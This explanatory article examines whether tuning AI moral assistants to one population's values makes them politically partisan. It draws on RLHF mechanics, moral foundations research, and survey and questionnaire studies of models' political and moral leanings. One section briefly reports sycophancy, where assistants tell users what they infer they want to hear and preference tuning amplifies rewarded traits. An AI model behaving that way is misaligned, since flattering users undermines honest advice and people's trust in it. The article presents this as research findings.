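# Political partisanship in AI moral assistants that match one group's values

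## What is the objection to matching a moral assistant to one group's values?

A moral assistant is an AI system that people use for advice or verdicts on what is right or wrong. General chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are moral assistants whenever someone asks them a moral question. Developers have to decide whose moral judgments the answers should resemble. One option is to match a group, which means choosing a population and making the model's moral judgments agree with that population's as closely as possible.

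Critics argue that any group's moral intuitions lean towards one political side, so an assistant that matches the group will lean the same way. They predict that competing companies will then serve different political camps with different assistants, and that people will lose a shared basis for arguing about right and wrong. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where taking a side usually means siding with Democrats or Republicans, so it may not apply to countries with different parties and disputes.

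### Two answers about a wedding

Suppose a thirty-year-old woman is planning a small civil wedding. Her parents want a religious ceremony with the whole extended family and say anything less would shame them. She asks an assistant whether she owes it to them to agree.

One good answer is that she doesn't. The marriage is hers, so she can listen kindly to her parents and then do what she and her partner think best. Another good answer is that she probably does, because a wedding joins two families, her parents put her first for decades, and a one-day ceremony is a small thing to give them in return. Neither answer depends on a factual mistake, and thoughtful people give both.

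Questions like hers are common. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) analysed 369,161 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Family matters made up 21% of the situations and weddings another 4.2%. In the most common type of dilemma, present in 44% of posts, a person did or wanted to do something that someone in a relationship with them disapproved of. Reddit's users are young, but the team found similar dilemmas in a representative sample of 510 Americans.

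Current assistants' advice tends to favour individual choice on such questions. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. In one of them, a family is already planning the user's marriage to someone for whom the user feels nothing. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with survey answers from the same countries. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and 1.78 points more on the arranged marriage. The comparison is rough, because attitudes to divorce stood in for attitudes to arranged marriage and the scoring models may have the same bias as the models they scored. Models also do not always favour the child's choice. In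 a dilemma from *C-VARC* (2025), a Chinese collection of value rules, GPT-4o, Llama and three Chinese model families gave priority to a child's preferences, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave priority to parental authority.

Suppose a developer trains a model on one population's answers to thousands of such questions. If most of those people would side with the parents, the assistant will tend to do so too. The developer may never have thought about weddings, but decided which side the assistant would tend to take by choosing whose answers to collect.

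Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took US survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and built eleven training sets in which the Democratic share of the answers rose from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. They then trained a copy of the same Llama model on each set, so the copies differed only in whose answers they had trained on. Among answers that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democratic majority ranged from 0% in one copy to 99% in another. The test reworded questions that the training had covered, and these asked for survey opinions rather than posing family dilemmas. The result therefore shows how completely a developer can install a group's answers, but not how far the training affects answers to other questions.

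### How a model acquires moral judgments

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Nobody grades its moral answers at this stage, but it learns which moral arguments are common in that text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled four open collections of such text for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Most documents had no political leaning. Among those that did, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

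The next step is tuning, further training that changes how the model answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to make similar answers more probable. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt. These rankings are a form of preference feedback, which means judgments of which answer is better. The researchers used them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

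A little arithmetic explains how a majority among raters can turn into near-unanimity in the assistant. The reward model gives every answer a score $r$. The usual formula, which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set out, turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the answer that sides with the parents. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is then the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. Training moves the assistant towards the higher-scoring answer, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it near its starting point. If the assistant started evenly divided, training it to completion would give odds of $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$ in the parents' favour. These odds are 7 to 3 when $\beta$ is 1, the same as among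 the raters, but about 4,800 to 1 when $\beta$ is 0.1, so the assistant would almost never give the answer that the other 30 raters preferred. Real training stops well short of this limit, but Liu and colleagues still found that their models' answers were more lopsided than the data on questions the training had covered. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the training mix.

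Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one of them. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and ruled on hard cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and the company had drawn the first of those customers from its employees' circles. Users therefore shape a model through the prompts they write and, where a company collects ratings from live conversations, through the responses they like.

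Raters' values can affect a model only if the answers they compare express different values. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout tuning, and found that training on written examples set most of them, often very early. Standard preference feedback then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the team built pairs that did differ, preference feedback changed the models' stances. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that real raters' values have modest effects. The team collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives'. Technical choices, such as whether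 to keep raters' disagreements or average them away, had larger effects.

The last population is the very small group of people who write the rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, names Amanda Askell as primary author and credits a few main contributors. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Companies can consult more widely. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with its rules, and made some changes where they didn't, but the company still decided which changes to make. Such rules bear directly on the wedding. Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, points out that many ethical traditions put family or community ahead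 of individual autonomy, and that Anthropic admits its framework is not fully neutral between ethical positions.

### Why match a group at all

A developer can check a model's answers in arithmetic or chemistry against the correct ones, but moral questions have no agreed answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) argues that subjective questions in general have no correct response to steer a model towards, and that any response, even a refusal, encodes an opinion. Researchers therefore rely on human judgments. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) takes the typical approach of using them as a benchmark because there is no objective one, but warns that annotators disagree and have their own biases.

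There is a decent case for matching a moral assistant to one group's values. Outsiders can check its agreement with a named population more easily than its agreement with a developer's private ethical theory. A developer who declines to match any group still ships a model full of judgments from the people who wrote its training text, rated its answers and set its rules, and nobody picked that group on purpose.

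Measuring agreement has two weaknesses, though. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared people and models on 500 moral cases and found that models often reached the majority's verdict for different reasons. One adviser might tell the bride to give way out of gratitude to her parents, and another because a family quarrel would make everyone miserable. Advisers who agree about this wedding for such different reasons may well disagree about the next one. The more serious weakness is that people disagree with each other, so a model can't agree with everyone. Santurkar and colleagues note, for example, that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

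### The objection in four claims

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested training different models for groups that endorse different values. They conceded that such models might still affect the wider society. The objection concerns this effect and consists of four claims.

1. Moral judgment follows politics.
2. Tuning carries the politics over into the model.
3. Market pressure splits assistants by political camp.
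4. The split damages shared moral discussion.

Moral judgment follows politics only if a person's party predicts their verdicts on the questions people bring to assistants, and not just on abortion or guns. Research on moral foundations (five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) gives some reason to expect this, since liberals and conservatives weigh them differently on average. The bride's question touches on loyalty and authority. But religion, age or country of birth may predict people's answers to it better than party does, and many dilemmas on the Reddit forum, such as how to split the rent, may not divide the parties at all. If party predicts little, a developer who matches a group still takes a side about weddings, but not a political one.

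The claim that tuning a model to a group's morals also gives it the group's politics holds if training on the group's moral judgments changes the model's answers to political questions outside the training data. Early evidence favours the claim. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reports that models change their place on a political quiz when researchers give them different moral values, in directions that a small human sample also showed. Liu and colleagues found that training a model on a party's answers also shifted its answers towards that party on questions left out of the training, though more weakly. The claim could still fail, even in a country where the parties disagree about everything, if the answers that raters compare hardly differ in values, as in the standard data that Bhatia and colleagues examined. Preference feedback would then teach the model little about the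 raters' politics.

The claim about markets assumes that users would care enough about an assistant's politics to choose by it (political sorting), and that companies would respond by giving different camps different answers (segmentation). *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) examines what could follow once users have sorted themselves. The researchers tuned two copies of a small model, one on Democratic-leaning feedback and one on Republican-leaning feedback, and the copies chose different answers to 40.9% of unseen questions. They had picked questions with a large partisan gap, and the result doesn't show whether users will sort in the first place. People may instead choose an assistant for its price or its skill at spreadsheets. A single assistant with a political lean, meaning a measured tendency to give answers that one side favours, could then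 end up serving everybody, which would be a fair but separate complaint.

The market for AI assistants can also split along political lines without anyone tuning an assistant to a group's moral values. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. The chatbot cited conservative outlets, but its quiz answers still scored on the left. Users can therefore recognise an assistant as belonging to one side even when its answers lean the other way.

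The claim about moral discussion is the hardest to test. It holds only if people rely on assistants enough for different advice to change how they deal with one another, and if the harm goes beyond what partisan newspapers and separate churches already do. Brookings warns that fractured chatbots may feed polarisation and undermine trust, and Santurkar and colleagues mention echo chambers as a possible side effect of models that adapt to a group, but neither measured the effect. If the bride's assistant gives advice that favours her and her parents' assistant gives advice that favours them, both sides might come to the discussion with better arguments and a clearer idea of what is at stake, or both might come certain that the matter is closed. Shared discussion could also suffer without any split, if one dominant assistant gave every family the same advice.

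The full objection holds only if all four claims are true. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of about 24%. Parts of the objection can still matter if one of the claims is false.

### Partisan, wrong, biased or obliging

A partisan assistant is one whose answers on contested moral questions regularly fall on the same political side. People also use the word for other faults, which have different remedies. For example, if an assistant wrongly tells the bride that the law requires her parents' consent, a developer can fix the error by looking up the law, without asking any group for its values.

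Bias about persons is unequal treatment of the people who ask or the people they ask about. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models recommended different salaries depending on the user's apparent identity. An assistant that told daughters to obey their parents and sons to please themselves would also be biased in this way. A partisan assistant might give everyone the same one-sided advice, regardless of sex or party, and so be partisan without this bias.

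An assistant may also tell users what it infers they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that tuning on people's preferences amplifies the traits that people reward. This need not favor flattery, since specific, concrete answers were the strongest predictor of high ratings in that study. Under OpenAI's current rules, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users may explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

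The difference matters for evidence, because an obliging assistant with no steady lean of its own will look liberal to a researcher who poses as a liberal and conservative to one who poses as a conservative. It also matters for the objection, because the bride and her parents could get opposite verdicts from the same obliging assistant even though no company had designed it to serve both sides.

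## How far do moral judgments divide along party lines?

Democrats and Republicans agree about most of the concrete wrongs that researchers have asked them to judge, but disagree sharply about a smaller number of public issues. The best-known theory of moral disagreement suggests a deeper divide, in which the two sides have different ideas of what morality covers. If the theory is right, an assistant that matches one side's morals could take that side on almost any question.

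### Moral foundations theory

According to moral foundations theory, people judge right and wrong mostly by quick intuition, and their intuitions come from at least five evolved psychological systems, called foundations. Care concerns suffering and protecting the vulnerable. Fairness concerns rights and reciprocity, loyalty concerns one's group, authority concerns duty and respect, and purity concerns disgust, chastity and the sacred. The theory's proponents think everyone is born with an early form of all five, which upbringing and culture then change. They call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

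In *When Morality Opposes Justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) applied moral foundations theory to politics. They argued that, as a first approximation, liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five of the theory's foundations. They concluded that conservatives have many moral concerns that liberals don't recognise as moral.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, tested this in four studies. In the first, 1,613 adults rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral thinking, such as whether someone was denied their rights. The researchers avoided topics like gun rights so that participants wouldn't just repeat their side's position. Liberals rated care and fairness higher than conservatives did, and conservatives rated the binding foundations higher. The differences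 were modest. On average, participants who were one standard deviation more conservative rated a foundation a quarter of a standard deviation higher or lower.

The second study asked 2,212 people in the United States whether they agreed with moral statements, for example that chastity is still an important virtue for teenagers. The political differences were larger here, at 0.57 to 0.67 standard deviations for the binding foundations and 0.32 to 0.43 for care and fairness. In the third study, 8,193 volunteers said how much money they would want to do things like kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship. Conservatives asked for considerably more than liberals to violate loyalty, authority or purity.

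In the last study, the team counted moral words in 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. Unitarians used more care and fairness words, and Baptists used more authority and purity words. Unitarians also used more loyalty words, contrary to the prediction, but raters who read the passages without knowing their source found that Unitarians often used these words to reject group loyalty.

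Across the studies, liberals put care and fairness well above the other three foundations, while conservatives weighed all five more evenly. People of all political views still treated care and fairness as important. The samples were far from representative. The first study had 902 liberals and only 264 conservatives, all volunteers on a research website. Graham and colleagues warned that their averages might not hold for the population, but they cited an early report from a nationally representative survey that found the same pattern.

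### What the questionnaire measures

Most later research relies on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham, Nosek and colleagues developed from similar ratings and statements and presented in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011). Critics object that it asks people to describe their own morality. If moral judgment is quick and intuitive, people may not know what drives it, and a conservative may say that authority matters because conservatives are supposed to say so. The 2009 paper acknowledged that its first study measured people's theories about themselves, and its other studies were designed partly to address this problem.

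Those studies had weaknesses of their own. Some statements in the second were about government policy, such as putting the nation's well-being ahead of other nations', so part of the political gap came from the choice of statements. People also answered the loyalty statements inconsistently. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items on a scale, was 0.24, when researchers usually want about 0.7. In the third study, after adjustments for age, gender, education and religious attendance, conservatives were slightly more reluctant than liberals to violate care and fairness too. Graham and colleagues suggested that conservatives dislike trading away any moral rule, and that offers of money brought this out. That may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

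Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, tested the questionnaire more directly. They showed 2,375 Americans and 1,598 Britons pairs of short stories and asked which act was worse. One pair compared a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Each of the 74 stories described a violation of one foundation, and none was overtly political. They then estimated how severe each group found each act. The correlation between liberals' and conservatives' estimates was 0.91 in the United States and 0.94 in Britain, where 1 means perfect agreement about relative severity. It was 0.95 between Trump and Biden voters, and 0.82 even between strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States.

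The researchers also asked 2,321 other Americans to compare items from the questionnaire itself. The correlation between liberals' and conservatives' judgments fell to 0.37, and between those of strong liberals and strong conservatives it was close to zero, though both estimates were imprecise. Both experiments used the same pairwise format, so this drop must come largely from what people were comparing. People with different politics describe their principles differently but judge particular acts in much the same way. Conservatives gave loyalty somewhat more weight in both experiments, but on average they still rated the disloyal acts as less serious than the cruel ones.

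Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that the fairness stories were mostly about people getting what they deserve, which a later version of the theory no longer treats as a mainly liberal concern. Blumenau and Lauderdale answer that the later version predicts conservatives will care more than liberals about whether people get what they deserve, and they found no such pattern. Defenders can also point out that stories without politics will understate political disagreement. The researchers left politics out on purpose, because people's views on an issue like abortion may come from their party rather than from any underlying moral intuition. That makes sense for a test of the theory, but people also ask AI assistants about political issues like abortion.

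Other critics accept that liberals and conservatives differ but explain the differences in another way. *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* traces them to psychological motives. Haidt and Graham had objected that an earlier theory of this type, which explained conservatism partly as a way to reduce fear and uncertainty, showed contempt for conservative principles. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports that liberals and conservatives both endorsed the foundations more strongly when the acts in question affected their own group. Blumenau and Lauderdale also cite research in which changes in people's ideology predicted later changes in their moral attitudes, but not the reverse. Moral judgment may therefore follow politics partly because people adjust their morals to suit their side.

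*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account based on twelve studies. It argues that liberals and conservatives both care about harm but disagree about who is especially vulnerable to it, and that these assumptions about vulnerability usually predict moral judgments better than moral foundations do. If it is right, an assistant could give care and fairness the weight that both parties give them and still take a side on policing because of its assumptions about who is vulnerable. Moral foundations scores would not show this, which is a reason for caution about studies that give the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to language models.

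### Three kinds of moral question

How far party predicts moral judgment depends on the question, so it helps to separate near-universal wrongs, everyday conflicts and contested issues.

**Near-universal wrongs** are acts that almost everyone condemns, whatever their politics. *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 641 Democrats and Republicans about six of them: wrongful imprisonment, tax fraud, embezzlement, animal abuse, watching child pornography and cheating on a spouse. Fewer than 5% approved of any of these acts and the parties hardly differed, according to *People Overestimate Political Opponents’ Immorality*, a Scientific American article by three of the researchers.

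People's beliefs about the other party were much less accurate. In one of the team's eight main studies, about 700 Americans estimated on average that 23% of their political opponents would approve of such acts. Offering half of the participants a 50-cent bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Participants also estimated that 13% of their own side would approve, so some of the error is a general tendency to overestimate small percentages, and only about 10 points of it is specific to opponents.

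Two of the other studies looked for the same belief in tweets and in a survey. In 5.8 million tweets by 5,806 partisans, words such as "rapist" and "thief" were no more common in political discussion than elsewhere in 2013, but they became more common there in later years. In the survey, 346 Democrats and Republicans expected the average member of their own party to condemn 6.6 of seven wrongs, and the average opponent to condemn 5.3. Participants who expected their opponents to condemn fewer wrongs also dehumanised them more and were less willing to talk to them.

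The remaining five studies were experiments that tried to correct the belief:

- **Meeting an opponent on paper (202 people).** Participants dehumanised a political opponent less after learning that he condemned six basic wrongs. Slightly more of them signed up for news from a cross-party organisation, but the increase was not statistically significant.
- **Puzzle teams (174 people).** The same information cut the share who asked to swap a teammate from the other party from 26% to 12%.
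- **A larger, representative sample (810 people).** The share who swapped fell from 17% to 10%, and participants no longer dehumanised opponents more than allies.
- **A comparison with shared hobbies (600 people).** Learning that an opponent condemned basic wrongs reduced dehumanisation more than learning that the opponent enjoyed the same activities.
- **Effects on the whole party (326 people).** Participants who learned that one opponent condemned six wrongs estimated that 9% of the opposing party approved of such acts, compared with 15% in the control group. Learning that the opponent condemned a single wrong did not change the estimate.

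An assistant that matched either party's values would condemn embezzlement, so condemning acts that nearly everyone considers wrong doesn't make it partisan. Such judgments make up a large part of what people mean by morality.

**Everyday conflicts** are questions like the bride's, where people disagree with others in their own party. The 74 stories are the best evidence on how much party matters here, but they don't quite test her question. Participants judged which of two wrongs was worse, while the bride wants to know whether refusing her parents would be wrong at all. A high correlation also doesn't show how large the gap between parties is on any one question. With about 380 comparisons per story in the United States, the experiment could detect only fairly large gaps on individual stories.

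Other results also suggest small differences. In Puryear and colleagues' survey of 346 partisans, 9% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans called cheating on a spouse acceptable, a gap that could easily be due to chance. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes experiments that separately measure how an act's consequences and the moral norms against it affect people's answers to moral dilemmas. Liberals were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives, but the two groups did not reliably differ in their sensitivity to norms. On a family dilemma, a liberal might therefore be slightly more willing to recommend whatever makes most people happy. None of these results directly measures the party gap on family dilemmas, and a survey asking members of both parties about a few hundred such dilemmas would be more informative.

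Small gaps among people can still become large gaps between assistants. Suppose 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans side with the bride, and a developer tunes one model on each party's preferences. Under the earlier formula, with a penalty strength of 0.1, the fully trained Democratic model would side with the bride 69% of the time and the Republican model 31% of the time. The 4-point gap among people would become a 38-point gap between models. Real training stops earlier, but an assistant could still become more partisan on this question than the people it learned from.

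**Contested issues** are those on which the parties' majorities disagree. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of research on moralised politics, lists fossil fuels, vaccination, illegal immigration, gender-affirming care for minors and public spending to reduce poverty among the disputed issues in the United States. A person's party is often a good guide to their view on these issues. But Graham, Nosek and Haidt found in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* that partisans exaggerate how far the two sides' moral values differ, partly because they imagine typical members of their own side as more extreme than they are. A developer who wants to match conservatives should therefore ask them for their own judgments rather than what a typical conservative would say.

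### Who supplies the everyday judgments

Many tests of models' moral judgment use verdicts from "Am I the Asshole", the Reddit forum that Yudkin and colleagues analysed. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) explain that members post their verdicts as comments and vote on them, and that after 18 hours a bot labels the post with the top-scoring comment's verdict. They note that the training data for Delphi, an AI system built to give moral verdicts, included part of the forum. A researcher who uses only the official label misses the verdicts of members who disagreed with it.

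*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) kept the disagreement among commenters by comparing the share of people who found each act acceptable with the share of models' answers that did. It used 51,776 judgments on 1,618 dilemmas from the forum. Commenters were split between 50–50 and 60–40 on 324 of the dilemmas. Models matched people well when commenters nearly all agreed and much worse when they were divided, often because the models kept giving the same verdict. A test made up of easy cases would therefore make a model look better than it is on the cases where people most want advice.

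The commenters' politics are hard to determine because Reddit doesn't ask members for their party. Russo and colleagues estimated each commenter's party from the other Reddit forums where they had posted, and warned that the community may not represent the wider public. Reddit's users are young, and younger Americans vote Democratic more often than older ones, so the American commenters are probably more left-leaning than the country as a whole. American party labels also don't fit the forum's members from other countries.

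Paid crowd workers are the other common source of moral judgments. Puryear and colleagues recruited 497 of them for one study through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. The sample had 240 Democrats, 106 Republicans, 133 independents and 18 others, which is more than two Democrats for every Republican. By comparison, the two main candidates in the 2024 presidential election finished less than two percentage points apart. The study is only one sample, and researchers who anticipate the imbalance can set quotas to correct it.

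A skewed pool does little harm on everyday conflicts. If 70% of each party would side with the bride, so would 70% of any mixture of the two. But suppose 80% of Democrats give one answer on a contested issue and 80% of Republicans give the opposite answer. A pool with equal numbers from each party would split 50–50, while the 346 partisans in that sample would favour the Democratic answer by 62% to 38%. If a developer treated the majority answer as correct, the test would reward the Democratic position on every issue of this kind, even though nobody intended it to.

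### A hundred questions

In a hypothetical test of 100 moral questions, the majorities of both parties agree on 90. The other 10 are about contested issues such as abortion and immigration. Model A gives the Democratic majority's answer to all 100. Model B makes mistakes but has no political lean. It contradicts both majorities on 5 of the 90 shared questions and matches each party's majority on 5 of the 10 contested ones.

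| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Republican majority | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with the Democratic majority | 100% | 90% |
| Contested questions answered the Democratic way | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Model A and Model B each agree with Republicans 90% of the time. Whenever Model A disagrees with the Republican majority, it takes the Democratic side of a political dispute, whereas half of Model B's disagreements with Republicans are mistakes that Democrats would object to as well. A developer who reported only the 90% agreement rate would make the two models look equally fair to Republicans.

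The score also depends on the mix of questions. If a test has $n$ questions and the parties' majorities disagree on $c$ of them, a model that always follows one party agrees with the other party's majority on a share of

$$1 - \frac{c}{n}$$

With 10 contested questions out of 100, that share is 90%. If the developer adds 900 questions about embezzlement, animal abuse and other near-universal wrongs, the share rises to 99%, although the model's answers on abortion and immigration haven't changed. To reveal the lean, the developer has to report results on the contested questions separately.

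How often users encounter Model A's partisan lean depends on what they ask. A Republican who shares the party's majority views would disagree with every answer on the 10 contested issues, but might never notice the lean if they asked only about weddings and rent.

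## Which way do current assistants lean?

Most current assistants lean left when Americans ask them about politics. Google's Gemini usually presents both sides, and Elon Musk's Grok has leaned left in some tests and right in others. The evidence on moral judgment is thinner. Recent models tend to rate cruelty and unfairness as more wrong than the average American does, and disloyalty and disobedience as less wrong, but that alone doesn't make their judgments closer to one party's. Developers replace their models every few months, so each result holds only for the versions researchers tested.

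### Survey answers before and after tuning

Santurkar and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2023. They compiled 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, into a dataset called OpinionQA. Pew records who gives which answer, so the team could work out how each of 60 groups, from Democrats to people over 65, had answered. They put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all released in 2022 or earlier.

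Before a model prints an answer, it assigns a probability to each option. The team read off these probabilities and compared them with the spread of answers in each group. Their measure was the Wasserstein distance, $W$. This is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one spread into the other, counted once for every step it moves along the scale of answers. If a question has $N$ options, the agreement score is

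$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

and a model's overall score with a group is the average over all the questions.

Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group divides evenly between the first two. A model that puts all its probability on the first option would have to move half of it one step to match the group, so $W$ is 0.5 and the score is about 0.83. A model that puts it all on the last option would have to move half of it two steps and half three steps, so the score is about 0.17. A score that only counted exact matches would not reflect how much further the last option is from the group's views.

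The scores for two of OpenAI's models show the pattern. OpenAI trained davinci only to predict text, but trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback as well.

| Survey group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The untuned model came closest to moderates and was about equally far from liberals and conservatives. The tuned model, text-davinci-003, came closest to liberals, but it matched every group, including liberals, less closely than the untuned model did. This is because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people in any group disagree with each other. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, higher than any real group of liberals would give him. Santurkar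 and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature.

They also noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models were liberal, well educated and well paid, roughly like the contractors Ouyang and colleagues hired to rate answers. This suggests the raters may have influenced the models' views, but OpenAI hasn't published the data behind its commercial models, and the two models in the table may differ in more than their tuning. AI21's tuned model stayed closest to moderates, so tuning with human feedback doesn't always move a model to the left.

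Nor did the liberal models lean the same way on everything. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were both closest to conservatives.

### Why a moral questionnaire gave the opposite answer

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, asking each question 50 times and taking the most common answer. From these answers they scored each model on the five foundations, then added up the differences between its scores and the average scores of various groups of people. A smaller total means a closer match.

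Most of the models were closest to conservatives. The version of GPT-3 that the team called DaVinci2 was 1.23 points from the conservatives in Graham and colleagues' 2009 study and 4.03 points from the liberals. PaLM was closest to conservative South Korean students and almost as close to moderate ones. DaVinci3, which OpenAI had apparently tuned with human feedback, was closest to moderate South Koreans, but it was still closer to conservative American students (2.90 points) than to liberal ones (3.87 points).

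Abdulhai and colleagues mostly tested untuned models, which partly explains the disagreement, since DaVinci3 was the only model in their study that didn't come closest to a conservative group. But DaVinci2 and DaVinci3 appear to be the same models as text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which Santurkar and colleagues found closest to liberals. The rest of the disagreement must come from differences between the tests.

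OpinionQA includes questions about political issues, while the Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers moral principles. Conservatives differ from other groups on the questionnaire by giving all five foundations similar weight, so any model that rates everything as fairly important will score like a conservative, whatever it answers about gun control. DaVinci2's scores followed this pattern, with care and fairness only a little ahead of the rest. When the researchers told DaVinci2 that it was politically conservative, it gave fairness less weight and its scores moved away from those of real conservatives. That would be odd if its usual answers reflected a conservative outlook.

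Blumenau and Lauderdale found that liberals and conservatives differed most on the questionnaire, even though the two groups judged particular acts in much the same way. The questionnaire results are therefore weak evidence that these models would have given conservative advice.

He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured tone instead of opinions. They had 36 models, including GPT-3.5, write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, and used software to score the emotions and moral foundations in each tweet. They compared the scores with those of real tweets from users they had classed as liberal or conservative based on the news outlets those users shared.

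On COVID-19, every model's emotional tone was closer to the liberals'. On abortion, the models' emotional tone was not significantly closer to either side's. Moral tone followed similar patterns. He and colleagues suggest that the models learned about COVID-19 largely from social media, where liberal voices were more common, whereas people on both sides had been writing about abortion for decades. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same model can sound liberal on one subject and not on another.

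People with the same opinion can differ in tone, though. One supporter of mask mandates might write about them with pride and another with grief. Nearly all the models were also further from both groups than the groups were from each other, so even the liberal-sounding tweets about COVID-19 didn't sound much like what liberals actually wrote.

### Moral judgment in newer models

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six developers to judge particular acts instead of abstract principles. The models, which included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3, read 116 short scenarios and rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of the scenarios describe a violation of one moral foundation. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In another, a girl takes the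 car after her curfew, against her father's orders. Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from a 2015 study.

The models ranked the acts in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated violations of care and fairness as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong. They were also stricter about liberty, which some versions of the theory treat as a sixth foundation. The biggest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the average American. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and Musk's xAI were closer.

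Kirgis interprets this as a liberal slant because moral foundations theory associates care and fairness with liberals. That may be right, but the study compared models with the average American, not with liberals and conservatives separately. If liberals and conservatives judge concrete acts as similarly as Blumenau and Lauderdale found, a model that is lenient about the disloyal employee could be much more lenient than both groups. Kirgis also offers a nonpolitical explanation, which is that developers deliberately train their models to be honest, and honesty often conflicts with loyalty. Comparing the models' ratings with each party's ratings of the same 116 scenarios would show whether the slant is partisan.

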